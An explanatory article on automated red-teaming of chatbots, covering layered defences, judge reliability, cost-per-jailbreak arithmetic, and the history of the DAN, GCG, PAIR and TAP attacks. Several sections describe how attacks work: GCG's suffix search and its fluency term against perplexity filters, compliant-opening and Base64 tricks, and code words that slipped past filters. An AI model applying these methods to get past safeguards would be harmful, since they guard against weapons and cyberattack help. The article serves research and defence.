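# Automated red-teaming of deployed chatbots and the cost of finding safety failures

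## Jailbreaks, safety filters and the cost of finding a failure

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model give help its developer meant it to refuse. The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok defend against jailbreaks mainly with refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and safety filters, which are separate components that check inputs, outputs or signals inside the model and can block an exchange. Companies and outside researchers look for failures in these defences by red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking the system. Red-teaming is automated when a program writes the attacks and scores the results. Such programs have produced large numbers of attacks since 2023, and finding a failure that once took a skilled person an afternoon may now cost a few dollars of computing.

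Most serious testing concerns a handful of subjects. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) chose chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, plus cyberattacks, for *AI Security Leaderboard*, a comparison of chatbots by the research nonprofit FAR.AI. They reasoned that developers have worked hardest to prevent help with biological weapons and hacking, so defences that fail there are probably weak elsewhere too.

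### One request through a deployed chatbot

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to improve a method for growing a toxin. In the simplest layout, an input filter checks the request, the model answers or refuses, an output filter checks the reply before the user sees it, and the company later reviews the account. In real products, these steps overlap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-tier monitor that scans every prompt and reply. The first tier is a fast classifier, a trained model that here sorts text only by topic. Because the toxin question touches biology, the classifier passes it to a slower second model, which places the reply in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

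The chatbot may already have refused, as OpenAI trained it to. If it starts to answer, in higher-risk cases another set of classifiers monitors the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally to produce each word. When the activations resemble those that precede harmful content, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue.

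The last layer is account-level monitoring, which looks at a user's queries together. An account that crosses a risk threshold may go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, after which OpenAI can tighten the account's filters, cut off some capabilities or ban it. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can tag each of their own users with an identifier. According to *Safety checks*, OpenAI's guide for those businesses, OpenAI may block an identifier, and repeated violations can lead to the whole organisation losing access. An ordinary customer who looks for jailbreaks violates the usage rules in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, which forbid attempts to circumvent safeguards.

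Systems check the same exchange many times partly because a request is often hard to judge on its own. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes an early design in which a gate rated each request and the model was defended only against the risky ones. Out of 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, the gate rated 116 as safe and let them through with no defence. The revised design has no gate and applies two measures to every request, one of them a review of the finished reply. This is a small academic system, and a company's classifier may well do better, but the weakness of judging a question without its answer is general. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, sorts detection methods by whether they examine inputs, outputs or internal states.

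Extra layers of defense help only to the extent that they stop attacks the other layers miss. If every prompt that defeats the refusal training also defeats the filter, the filter adds no protection. OpenAI therefore trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers.

### Which failures count

A chatbot that says something offensive once has failed, but nobody can do much with that one reply. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies distinguishes such one-off replies from universal jailbreaks, which are reusable techniques that work on most harmful requests in a domain. He compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe for repeatedly getting harmful and accurate information. Reuse matters because OpenAI expects a would-be weapon maker to need tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so the company worries less about a single reply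 that gets past one layer of safeguards.

Labelling even a single reply requires deciding what counts as a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues gave their human labellers detailed rules for this. A reply that delivers a working method is a jailbreak even if it opens with an apology. Generic replies don't count, however cheerfully they open, and neither do dangerous answers to a question the attacker didn't ask.

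Studies define a "universal" attack differently. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's paper on its own filters, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave red-teamers eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. A reply counted as harmful if it met at least half as many grading criteria as the reply of a model without safeguards. They called an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got more than five of the eight questions answered, and "universal" only if it got all eight answered. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI used 72 requests per domain and required success on at least three quarters of them. An attack that works on six requests in every eight would therefore be universal by FAR.AI's definition but not by Anthropic's, which makes the two groups' counts hard to compare.

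Some jailbreaks make the model's help less useful because they force it to write in riddles or code, which impairs its reasoning. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. A judge that checks only for compliance would miss this loss of accuracy. Timm and colleagues did not test accuracy either, though they point to newer research in which the loss disappears as models become more capable.

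### The loop and its judge

Automated red-teaming methods repeat the same loop. A program generates an attack and sends it to the target. A judge, usually a model rather than a person, decides from the reply whether the attack succeeded. The program then keeps, changes or discards the attack before trying again. Methods differ mostly in how they generate attacks. Some use a second language model to rewrite the prompt, some scramble characters at random, and some combine known tricks in new ways. White-box attacks can use the target model's internals, while black-box attacks use only its replies, which are all an outsider can see of a commercial chatbot.

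Static attacks are fixed in advance, while adaptive attacks change in response to the target. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, summarizes the adaptive process as "try, observe the refusal, tweak, repeat".

These studies usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, on which an attack works. That rate is only as reliable as the judge that decides which replies are harmful. In a hypothetical case where the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, a search that sends 10,000 variants of each request will produce about ten false alarms per request. If one flagged reply is enough to count the attack on a request as successful, the study will report a success rate near 100% even if the model never gave a harmful reply.

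*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies that one automatic judge had already marked as harmful, and tested four other judges on them. On a sample balanced between truly harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The test is hard because the plain refusals that any judge gets right had already been filtered out. It is still a fair test for automated red-teaming, because a search keeps only the replies that a judge has flagged. In one comparison, Best-of-N, an attack that sends many randomly altered copies of a prompt, had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false alarms. Voting among several judges did not solve the problem, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

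Judges also miss real successes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automatic verdicts with human ones on 596 replies. A classifier built for the task caught 97.4% of the real jailbreaks but raised some false alarms. Three general chat models used as judges caught between 6% and 65%. All the judges assessed the same replies, so a paper's choice of judge could change its headline figure about tenfold.

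As *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out, a judge's false alarms directly inflate the success rate, and a red-teaming program that learns from them will get better at fooling the judge. Missed successes make the program discard attacks that work, so the target looks safer than it is. When checked against human labels on 600 replies, FAR.AI's judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal only if it succeeds on most of a domain's requests, so a stray false alarm is very unlikely to make an attack look universal, but a run of misses can easily hide one that is.

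### What a first success costs

Let each try cost *c*, and let each try succeed with probability *p*, independently of the others. The attacker pays *c* for the first try. With probability 1 − *p* it fails, and she is back where she started, with the same expected bill ahead of her. The expected cost *E* therefore satisfies *E* = *c* + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives

*E* = *c*/*p*.

Suppose each try costs 2 cents and one try in 5,000 works. The first success then costs $100 on average, but an attacker still has a 37% chance of finding nothing after 5,000 tries. To have a 95% chance of success, she must budget for about 15,000 tries, or $300. A tester who spends $300 on the same target at the same price per try and finds nothing can conclude, with 95% confidence, that a success costs more than $100 on average, but not that no jailbreak exists. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for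 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* has since reported one that got the same model to help with cyberattacks.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI measures robustness by this kind of price, with a higher price meaning a better-defended model. Timm and colleagues' full formula adds terms for screening candidates cheaply, confirming the promising ones on many requests, and discounting near-duplicates.

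Both *c* and *p* can change. An adaptive attacker learns from refusals, which raises *p* over successive rounds, but each round requires more queries to the live system. Account-level monitoring raises *c* because attackers have to replace the accounts they lose. It also slows honest researchers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded commercial models partly because harmful queries so often led to account suspensions. A judge that catches only half of the real successes halves the measured *p* and so doubles the apparent cost per success.

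### What a repair costs, and what it buys

The defender's costs are harder to estimate. First the company has to learn that the attack exists, and attackers have little reason to tell it. OpenAI runs its own searches for attacks. One measured portion of its automated red-teaming of GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the compute used by the model under attack. Its testers had help that outsiders lack, including access to the model's private reasoning and to the internal safeguard policies. After the company learns of an attack, its engineers must change the model or the filter and then check the change. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions regression tests, which rerun jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to make sure they still fail, and a response team on duty around the clock.

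Fixing a safety failure also affects other users, because a stricter filter blocks more harmless requests (false positives). SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests biological safeguards, found that GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Between the same two models, the share of harmless biology requests that got through fell from 99% to 95.3%. These rates come from test questions and would be much lower in ordinary traffic, but stricter filters usually block more harmless requests there too. Better engineering can reduce this effect. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first filters of this type added 23.7% to computing costs and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. The redesign cut those figures to about 1% and 0.05%. On a hypothetical service with ten million harmless queries a day, it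 would reduce the number wrongly refused from 38,000 to about 5,000.

The safety a company gets for its money depends on which attacks the repair removes. If the attacker of the invented target draws at random from one million candidate prompts, of which 200 work, the success rate is still one in 5,000 and the expected cost of finding a working prompt is still $100. The company then learns of one working prompt and patches it. A patch is a change made to stop a particular reported attack, so 199 working prompts remain, and the expected cost rises to about $100.50. Fifty patches, each with its own discovery, repair and check, raise it to $133.

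Suppose instead that 180 of the 200 working prompts rely on the same trick, such as hiding the request in a cipher, and that the company trains a filter to recognise the trick in any wording. Twenty working prompts remain, and the cost of finding one rises to $1,000. An attacker who notices will stop trying ciphers. If cipher prompts made up half of her pool, her cost per success then falls to $500, so the filter loses part of its benefit once she adapts.

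| Invented example: 1,000,000 candidates at 2 cents each | Prompts that still work | Expected cost of a first success |
|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 200 | $100 |
| One prompt patched | 199 | about $100.50 |
| Fifty prompts patched | 150 | $133 |
| One class blocked, attacker unaware | 20 | $1,000 |
| One class blocked, attacker avoids it | 20 | $500 |

Real pools are larger than this. Timm and colleagues started from 67 techniques, most of them public, and counted more than a hundred million valid combinations. They rewrote the public prompts because they expected companies to have patched the exact wordings in circulation. In their account, the underlying mechanism carries over to a new prompt.

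Anthropic's redesign targets the mechanism behind a type of attack. Its older filters checked the question and the answer separately, and attackers got past them by getting the model to use code words, so that a reply about "food flavorings" was really about chemical reagents. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two filters with one classifier that checks each answer together with its question. Red-teamers had found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old system, about one in 53,000. Against the new one they found 2 in 226,000, or one in 113,000. By the *c*/*p* rule, the expected number of queries per find roughly doubled. Two finds are too few to estimate the ratio precisely, and the searchers were people, whose queries are not independent draws. Still, the redesign worked against codes nobody had reported yet, which patching a single prompt could not have done.

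It was also far from the tenfold jump in the invented example. Real classes don't have clear boundaries, and a filter trained on one disguise may not recognise the next. Whether repairing failures case by case can keep up with a program that finds them depends on how much of the attacker's pool each repair removes, and on whether defenders can pay for repairs faster than attackers can pay *c*/*p* for the next success.

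## 2022 to mid-2023: from hand-written jailbreaks to computed ones

In December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT's release, an electrical engineering student posted one of the best-known early jailbreaks for it on Reddit. The prompt asked the chatbot to play DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character free of OpenAI's restrictions. Business Insider reported that he wrote it in about an hour. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, the prompt stopped working within days for some users, who suspected that OpenAI was closing the loophole.

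Users replied with new versions. Vice dated DAN 5.0 to 4 February 2023 and reported that DAN 6.0 soon followed. Early that year Alex Albert set up Jailbreak Chat, a website where visitors could submit prompts, try other people's and vote on how well they worked (Fortune, 2023). Copying a prompt took no effort, but Scientific American pointed out that writing a new one after each patch took time. While both sides worked by hand, a company could hope to keep up by patching each prompt as it appeared.

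### Paying people to attack

Anthropic had already paid crowdworkers to do this kind of work. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports 38,961 attacks by 324 American workers, who held short conversations with a chatbot and tried to make it say harmful things. At each turn, a worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic used these choices to train a model that scores how harmless a reply is, then used the scores to build safer chatbots.

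The workers attacked four kinds of chatbot without knowing which kind they were talking to. One was a plain language model, and another had a prompt with examples of good conduct. A third generated 16 replies and showed only the two that the scoring model rated least harmful. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for replies that received high scores. By the scoring model's ratings, the fourth kind became harder to attack as it grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, while the others showed no such trend. The chatbot that chose among 16 replies was the hardest to attack overall, though Ganguli and colleagues thought it often stayed harmless by being evasive.

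Most workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation. They rated about 35% of their attempts as successful, so by the *c*/*p* rule a success cost roughly $4 to $5. The cost was low partly because some of the targets had little protection and an insult could count as a success. When three reviewers rated a sample of the conversations, they and the original attackers often disagreed about which attacks had worked.

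Nearly 39,000 attempts still left large gaps in coverage. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks, and nobody asked for malicious code, although the models' training data included Python. Anthropic staff found that they could get harmful replies from the reinforcement-learning model by asking it to play a malevolent character. The crowdworkers' attacks did not include this method, which DAN later made famous. Ganguli and colleagues called fully manual red-teaming expensive and possibly slow, and planned to compare it with automation.

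### One model questions another

A team at DeepMind had published an automated version that February. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one language model to write questions, a chatbot to answer them and a classifier to pick out the offensive answers. The question writer was Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, and the chatbot was a version of it. The classifier was a smaller model trained on conversations in which paid workers tried to provoke chatbots.

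In the simplest version, the researchers gave the question writer the beginning of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue the list. It produced 500,000 different questions, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. Few of the questions were themselves offensive. The chatbot had only an introductory prompt to guide its behavior, and ordinary small talk could lead it to give offensive replies, so most of these failures weren't jailbreaks.

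Perez and colleagues then tried to improve the question writer by showing it earlier successes as examples, fine-tuning it on them, and finally using reinforcement learning, with a reward that rose with the classifier's confidence that a reply was offensive. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model was meant to preserve variety. With a weak penalty, over 40% of questions drew an offensive reply, about eleven times the original rate. Most of this increase came from repeated use of one weakness. Asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible worked well, and 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible".

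The researchers used the same set-up to find other kinds of failure by changing the opening prompt or the detector, and they could typically devise a new prompt in a few minutes. Among the replies to the original questions, 1,709 repeated at least 13 consecutive words from the training data. When the program asked for phone numbers 100,000 times, 3,206 replies contained one, and some were real numbers that the chatbot presented as its own.

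Some findings also suggested fixes. For example, one offensive joke occurred 546 times in the training data, and developers could delete it there. Of the 100 phrases most closely associated with offensive replies, 37 did not appear in a comparable set of human-led conversations, so the program found things that people had missed. However, it could find only failures that its classifier recognised, and Perez and colleagues recommended using it alongside human testing.

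### Two explanations for jailbreaks

Neither project explained why a chatbot that refuses a request in one form will answer it in another. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes.

Wei and colleagues called the first explanation "competing objectives". Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these goals against one another. For example, an attacker can ask the model to begin its answer with a cheerful, compliant phrase. The model follows this instruction because it looks harmless. A refusal would then be a very unlikely continuation, so the model tends to answer the harmful request. To test this explanation, Wei and colleagues replaced the compliant phrase with a neutral greeting. The attack's success rate against GPT-4 on 32 harmful requests fell from 22% to 6%.

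The second cause, mismatched generalisation, is that refusal training covers fewer kinds of text than the model can understand. GPT-4 could follow instructions written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, but its refusal training had probably included few or no requests in that form. Encoded requests succeeded 34% of the time against GPT-4 but only 3% of the time against the smaller, less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo, which usually failed to understand them.

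These scores, like all the 2023 figures that follow, are for models that OpenAI and Anthropic replaced long ago. An attack that combined several simple tricks worked for 94% of the 32 requests on GPT-4 and 81% on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. On 317 new requests, the rates were 93% and 87%. For each of the original 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model.

The results for Claude v1.3 also gave an early indication of how well blocking a whole class of attacks can work. Wei and colleagues saw evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. The most effective Jailbreak Chat prompt, which worked on 75% of the requests with GPT-4, never worked on Claude. The training also made Claude refuse a harmless test request when it was placed inside one of these role plays. But an attacker who tried other kinds of prompt still succeeded on every request.

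The evidence for the two causes is indirect, because the companies kept their training data secret. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called them a prominent hypothesis and said the reasons for these failures were not understood well enough. Researchers continue to build on them anyway. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) used mismatched generalisation to predict that tricks a model resists individually can work when combined.

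If the explanation is right, larger models alone will not solve the problem, since each new ability needs matching safety training. A company also cannot rely on a filter much weaker than the chatbot it protects, because a filter that cannot decode Base64, for example, will not detect a harmful request written in it.

### Computing a jailbreak

Most of these attacks still began with a person's idea. Later in July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented a program that could produce new attacks without a person's idea for each one. Its method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), leaves the harmful request unchanged and calculates a suffix to add to it, a short string that usually looks like nonsense.

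A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Call the request *x*, the suffix *s*, and the tokens of a compliant opening *y*₁ to *y*ₕ. GCG searches for the suffix that minimises the loss

*L*(*s*) = −log *p*(*y*₁, …, *y*ₕ | *x*, *s*).

A low loss means the model is likely to begin by agreeing. Zou and colleagues relied on a tendency Wei and colleagues had described, in which a model that starts to comply usually carries on. They targeted only the opening of the answer because a request has many possible harmful answers, and a full answer written for one request would be useless as a target for another. The opening also restates the request because the program might otherwise find a suffix that makes the model agree to something else.

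For an image classifier, this kind of problem is fairly easy. The attacker computes a gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss, and adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that helps the attack. Text doesn't allow such small changes because there is nothing "in between" two tokens, as Zou, Wang and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Trying every suffix is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens.

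GCG uses the gradient as a rough guide and then checks its suggestions. It represents each token as a list of 32,000 numbers, with a one for the token in use and zeros for the rest. The gradient with respect to those numbers estimates how the loss would change if another token took that place. The estimate is unreliable, since replacing a token is a large jump, but it narrows the search. Each round has three steps:

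1. At each of the 20 positions, the program keeps the 256 replacements with the best estimates, which gives 5,120 possible swaps.
2. It picks 512 of these swaps at random and runs the model on each to measure the actual loss.
3. It makes the swap with the lowest loss and starts the next round from the new suffix.

Zou and colleagues ran 500 rounds, which comes to 256,000 test runs and 500 gradient calculations for one request and one model. Each round tested fewer than one in a thousand of the 640,000 possible swaps.

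Most of these techniques were already known. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, also ranked swaps by gradient and tested the best, but it considered swaps at only one position, chosen in advance. In one test, each method had to make a model output an exact harmful sentence. With the same number of test runs, GCG succeeded for 88% of the sentences on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and AutoPrompt for 25%. On Meta's Llama 2, GCG succeeded for 57% and AutoPrompt for 3%.

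### One suffix for many requests and models

A suffix that works for only one request saves an attacker little effort. To find one that works for many, Zou and colleagues searched for a suffix that lowered the total loss across 25 harmful requests. They began with one request and added the next only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. On 100 requests not used in the search, the suffix succeeded 98% of the time with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama 2.

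If several models share a vocabulary, the program can also add their gradients together and look for swaps that help against all of them. The search needs white-box access, so Zou and colleagues ran it on two sizes of Vicuna, and in one case also on two sizes of Guanaco, another open model. They then copied the suffixes into commercial chatbots. An attack transfers if it is found on one model and also works on another.

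According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the team had already been attacking Meta's open chatbot when Wang decided to try the attack on ChatGPT, and they were surprised that it worked. The table gives the results of the full test.

| Share of 388 harmful requests that succeeded, July 2023 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
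|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of two suffixes computed on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| One suffix computed on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

In the last row, a request counts as a success for the attacker if any of three suffixes works, or a fourth made by joining them. The test was harder for Google's PaLM 2 than for the other models because the researchers also generated eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful.

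Claude 2 held up far better than the rest, but the reason is unclear. Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's replies, so Zou and colleagues suspected that attacks on Vicuna transferred well to OpenAI's models because the models were similar. That would make the comparison unfair to OpenAI. They also noticed what looked like a separate content filter in Claude's chat interface. A suffix did work on Claude 2 after one of them led it through a simple word game that disguised the key terms. PaLM 2's results suggest that similarity between models doesn't fully explain why attacks transfer. Armando Solar-Lezama, a computer scientist at MIT, suggested to WIRED that the models share weaknesses because their developers train them on much the same text from the web.

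The paper measures computing effort in steps and gives no dollar price. A search over 25 requests and two models could take up to 12.8 million test runs, though the number would be lower because the program adds requests gradually. Longer searches were not always better. In the run with four models, the suffix worked best on commercial chatbots about halfway through, then became less effective as it fitted the open models too closely.

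More important for an attacker is how the cost is divided. Let a search cost *F*, let each query to the commercial chatbot cost *c*, and let the suffix work on a share *p* of requests. If the attacker uses it on *N* requests, the average cost per success is

(*F* + *Nc*)/(*Np*) = *F*/(*Np*) + *c*/*p*.

In a hypothetical case, the search costs $50, each query costs 2 cents and half the requests succeed. If the company blocks the suffix after four requests, each success has cost the attacker about $25. After 400 requests, that falls to 29 cents. A fast patch can therefore make an attack much more expensive, provided the attacker has to pay for a new search each time. The company cannot interrupt the search or detect it through account-level monitoring, because it runs on the attacker's own computers.

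### The companies block the strings

Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google and Anthropic about the attack a few days before publishing it. Metz (2023) reported the companies' responses in *The New York Times*. OpenAI said it was consistently making its models more robust, Google said it would keep improving Bard's guardrails, and Anthropic said it was researching ways to thwart such attacks, but none announced a general solution.

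The companies blocked the published suffixes, according to WIRED. Zico Kolter, one of the paper's authors, then sent the magazine new ones that worked on both ChatGPT and Bard. "We have thousands of these," he said. In terms of the cost formula, blocking one string did not force him to run a new search, because he could use another he had already found.

Zou and colleagues had expected this. On the project's web page, they predicted that some of the exact strings would stop working and called the number of possible attacks "virtually unlimited". In *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*, the security expert Bruce Schneier made the same point about patching the published example. In *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a talk dated that December, Kolter (2023) set out to demonstrate the attack live on ChatGPT. He chose GPT-3.5 and said that GPT-4 was harder to attack.

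Some blamed the open models that made the search possible. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #17* described the attack as another risk of Meta's decision to let anyone download Llama 2. Two of the paper's authors worked with the centre. But Solar-Lezama thought the study showed how much researchers need open models to examine these weaknesses. Withdrawing the models would have been difficult because people already had copies.

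Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, doubted that anyone could keep AI out of the hands of bad actors. He hoped the work would persuade safety researchers to focus less on aligning models and more on protecting likely targets of misuse, such as social networks.

### Filtering improbable text

Since most GCG suffixes look like gibberish, defenders had an obvious countermeasure, which was to block prompts that no ordinary user would write. A language model can measure how improbable a text is. The usual measure is perplexity, defined for a text of *n* tokens as

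exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁)).

A text's perplexity is 20 if the model gives each token a probability of 1 in 20, and 5,000 if it gives each token a probability of 1 in 5,000, as it might for a random string. The filter blocks any text whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

A long prompt can hide a short suffix from this test. If 200 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20 come before a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 5,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 33. The filter can avoid this by scoring short stretches of text separately, but that makes it more likely to block harmless users who paste in computer code, product numbers or a language that the scoring model predicts poorly.

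The attacker can also make the suffix more fluent by adding perplexity to the quantity that GCG minimises:

*L*(*s*) + *λ* log(perplexity of *s*).

The number *λ* sets how much weight the attacker gives to fluency. The extra condition makes the search harder by ruling out many suffixes, but some fluent attacks may still succeed. Some GCG suffixes already contained readable phrases, although the loss had no term for readability. Zou and colleagues warned about detectors in general, writing that attackers in computer vision had always managed to fool the detector and the model together. The filter does not stop role-play prompts such as DAN, which are in ordinary English, or attacks written entirely by a language model.

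Early tests of defences also had a measurement problem. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of 29 listed phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Under that rule, a meaningless reply counts as a jailbreak, and a harmful answer that includes the word "illegal" counts as a refusal. A defence that makes the chatbot reply with nonsense could therefore look like a failure, even though the attacker gets nothing useful.

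### What later work found

In 2023 Zou and colleagues thought it important to search for a suffix over many requests and models at once. *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports that suffixes computed for a single request on a single model tend to work on other requests and models too. If so, an attacker can skip much of the computing in the original method, and *F* is smaller than it seemed.

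Huang and colleagues also changed the objective so that the search directly suppresses the part of the model's internal processing responsible for refusals. Their attack succeeded 25% of the time against the Circuit Breaker defence, compared with 2.5% for ordinary GCG. Its success rates on OpenAI's hosted models were 76% for GPT-4o, 48% for o1-preview and 66% for o3-mini.

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examined why some suffixes work on many more requests than others. Just before a chatbot starts its reply, it processes a few fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. Successful suffixes have an unusually strong influence on the model's processing at that point, and the stronger the influence, the more requests the suffix works on. Attackers can use this finding to make suffixes up to five times as universal in some cases, without extra computation.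 Defenders can use it to weaken the influence, which at least halved the attacks' success rate with little loss of usefulness. Each success then takes at least twice as many queries, which attackers can still afford if a query costs only a few cents.

The 2025 transfer rates do not show how well GCG would work against the hosted systems of late 2026, because companies have since replaced the models tested and added defences that the original method does not address. A suffix copied from the 2023 paper would very probably fail today. A newly computed one might still get past a model's refusal training, but GCG optimises only the first few words of the reply, and OpenAI's monitor for GPT-6 Astra scans the whole reply. Outsiders cannot compute a gradient for the monitor because they have no access to its internals.

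## Late 2023 to 2024: language models that write attacks, and the search for variety

In October 2023, Chao, Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. Their method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), has one language model write attacks on another and revise them after each refusal. Unlike GCG, it needs only the chatbot's replies.

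Searches of this kind were cheap, but they tended to find the same attack repeatedly. In 2024, researchers therefore put much of their work into finding varied attacks and deciding when two attacks are really different. The success rates from 2023 and 2024 are now only of historical interest.

### Rewriting after each refusal

PAIR uses an attacker model, a target chatbot and a judge, and repeats four steps:

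1. The attacker reads the harmful request and a description of its task, and writes a prompt.
2. The target answers the prompt without seeing any earlier attempts.
3. The judge decides whether the answer is a jailbreak.
4. If it is not, the attacker sees the prompt, the answer and the verdict, assesses its progress and writes a new prompt.

Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations for each request and stopped each after three attempts, for a maximum of 90 queries. Most successes came on the first or second attempt, and when conversations ran past 50 attempts, the attacker got stuck in a loop. Starting a new conversation usually helped more than revising again, which is consistent with later work on repeated sampling.

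The paper's figure for "queries per success" covers only the searches that succeeded. Under the *c*/*p* rule, failed searches also count, and each uses all 90 queries. With GPT-4, 48 of 100 requests succeeded after an average of 23.7 queries and 52 failed, so each success took (48 × 23.7 + 52 × 90)/48, or about 121 queries.

| PAIR on 100 harmful requests | Requests that succeeded | Queries in a successful search | Queries per success, counting failed searches |
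|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 | 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | 119 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 121 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 56.0 | about 2,200 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | about 2,900 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – | no success in 9,000 |

GCG, the gradient search from July 2023, used about 256,000 test runs per request and succeeded on 56% of the same requests with Vicuna, or about 457,000 runs per success, compared with 22 queries for PAIR. A successful PAIR search on Vicuna took 34 seconds and cost $0.026 in fees, while GCG took 1.8 hours on a specialised processor. If the processor rents for $2 an hour, one GCG search costs $3.60, well over a hundred times as much as the PAIR search.

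Unlike GCG, PAIR sends every attempt to the live chatbot, so an attacker who needs 121 queries may leave more than a hundred failed attempts on her account for the company to notice.

PAIR's prompts are ordinary prose, so filters for improbable text have little to detect. On Vicuna, a perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate from 56% to 3% but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%. On GPT-3.5, however, PAIR's rate fell from 51% to 17%.

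The attacker model has to comply when asked to write jailbreaks. Against Vicuna, the open model Mixtral found jailbreaks for 88% of the requests, while GPT-3.5 found them for only 69%. Chao and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5's own safety training made it less effective as an attacker.

### Branching and pruning

PAIR follows one line of revisions in each conversation. Two months after PAIR, *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which lets the search branch. The attacker writes four variations of each current prompt. A second model discards any that have strayed from the original request, because sending the target a different, harmless question would waste a query. The target answers the rest, and the second model scores each answer from 1 to 10. The search ends if an answer scores 10. Otherwise, the ten highest-scoring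 prompts go on to the next round, for up to ten rounds.

On 50 harmful requests, TAP succeeded more often than PAIR with nearly every model. With GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests and averaged 28.8 queries per request, while PAIR succeeded on 60% and averaged 39.6. These averages include failed searches, so dividing them by the success rates gives 32 queries per success for TAP and 66 for PAIR. Both methods needed more queries per success with Claude 3 Opus. TAP used twice as many queries per request as PAIR on that model, but it succeeded on 60% of requests rather than 24%, so it needed fewer queries per success, 194 against PAIR's 229.

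Mehrotra and colleagues also removed each part of the method in turn, using GPT-4 Turbo as the target. The full method succeeded on 84% of requests, with an average of 22.5 queries per request. Without branching, the success rate fell to 48%, even though the researchers repeated the smaller search 40 times to compensate. Without the check for off-topic prompts, the success rate fell to 72% and the average rose to 55.4 queries. Off-topic prompts can get high scores and displace useful ones from the ten kept after each round.

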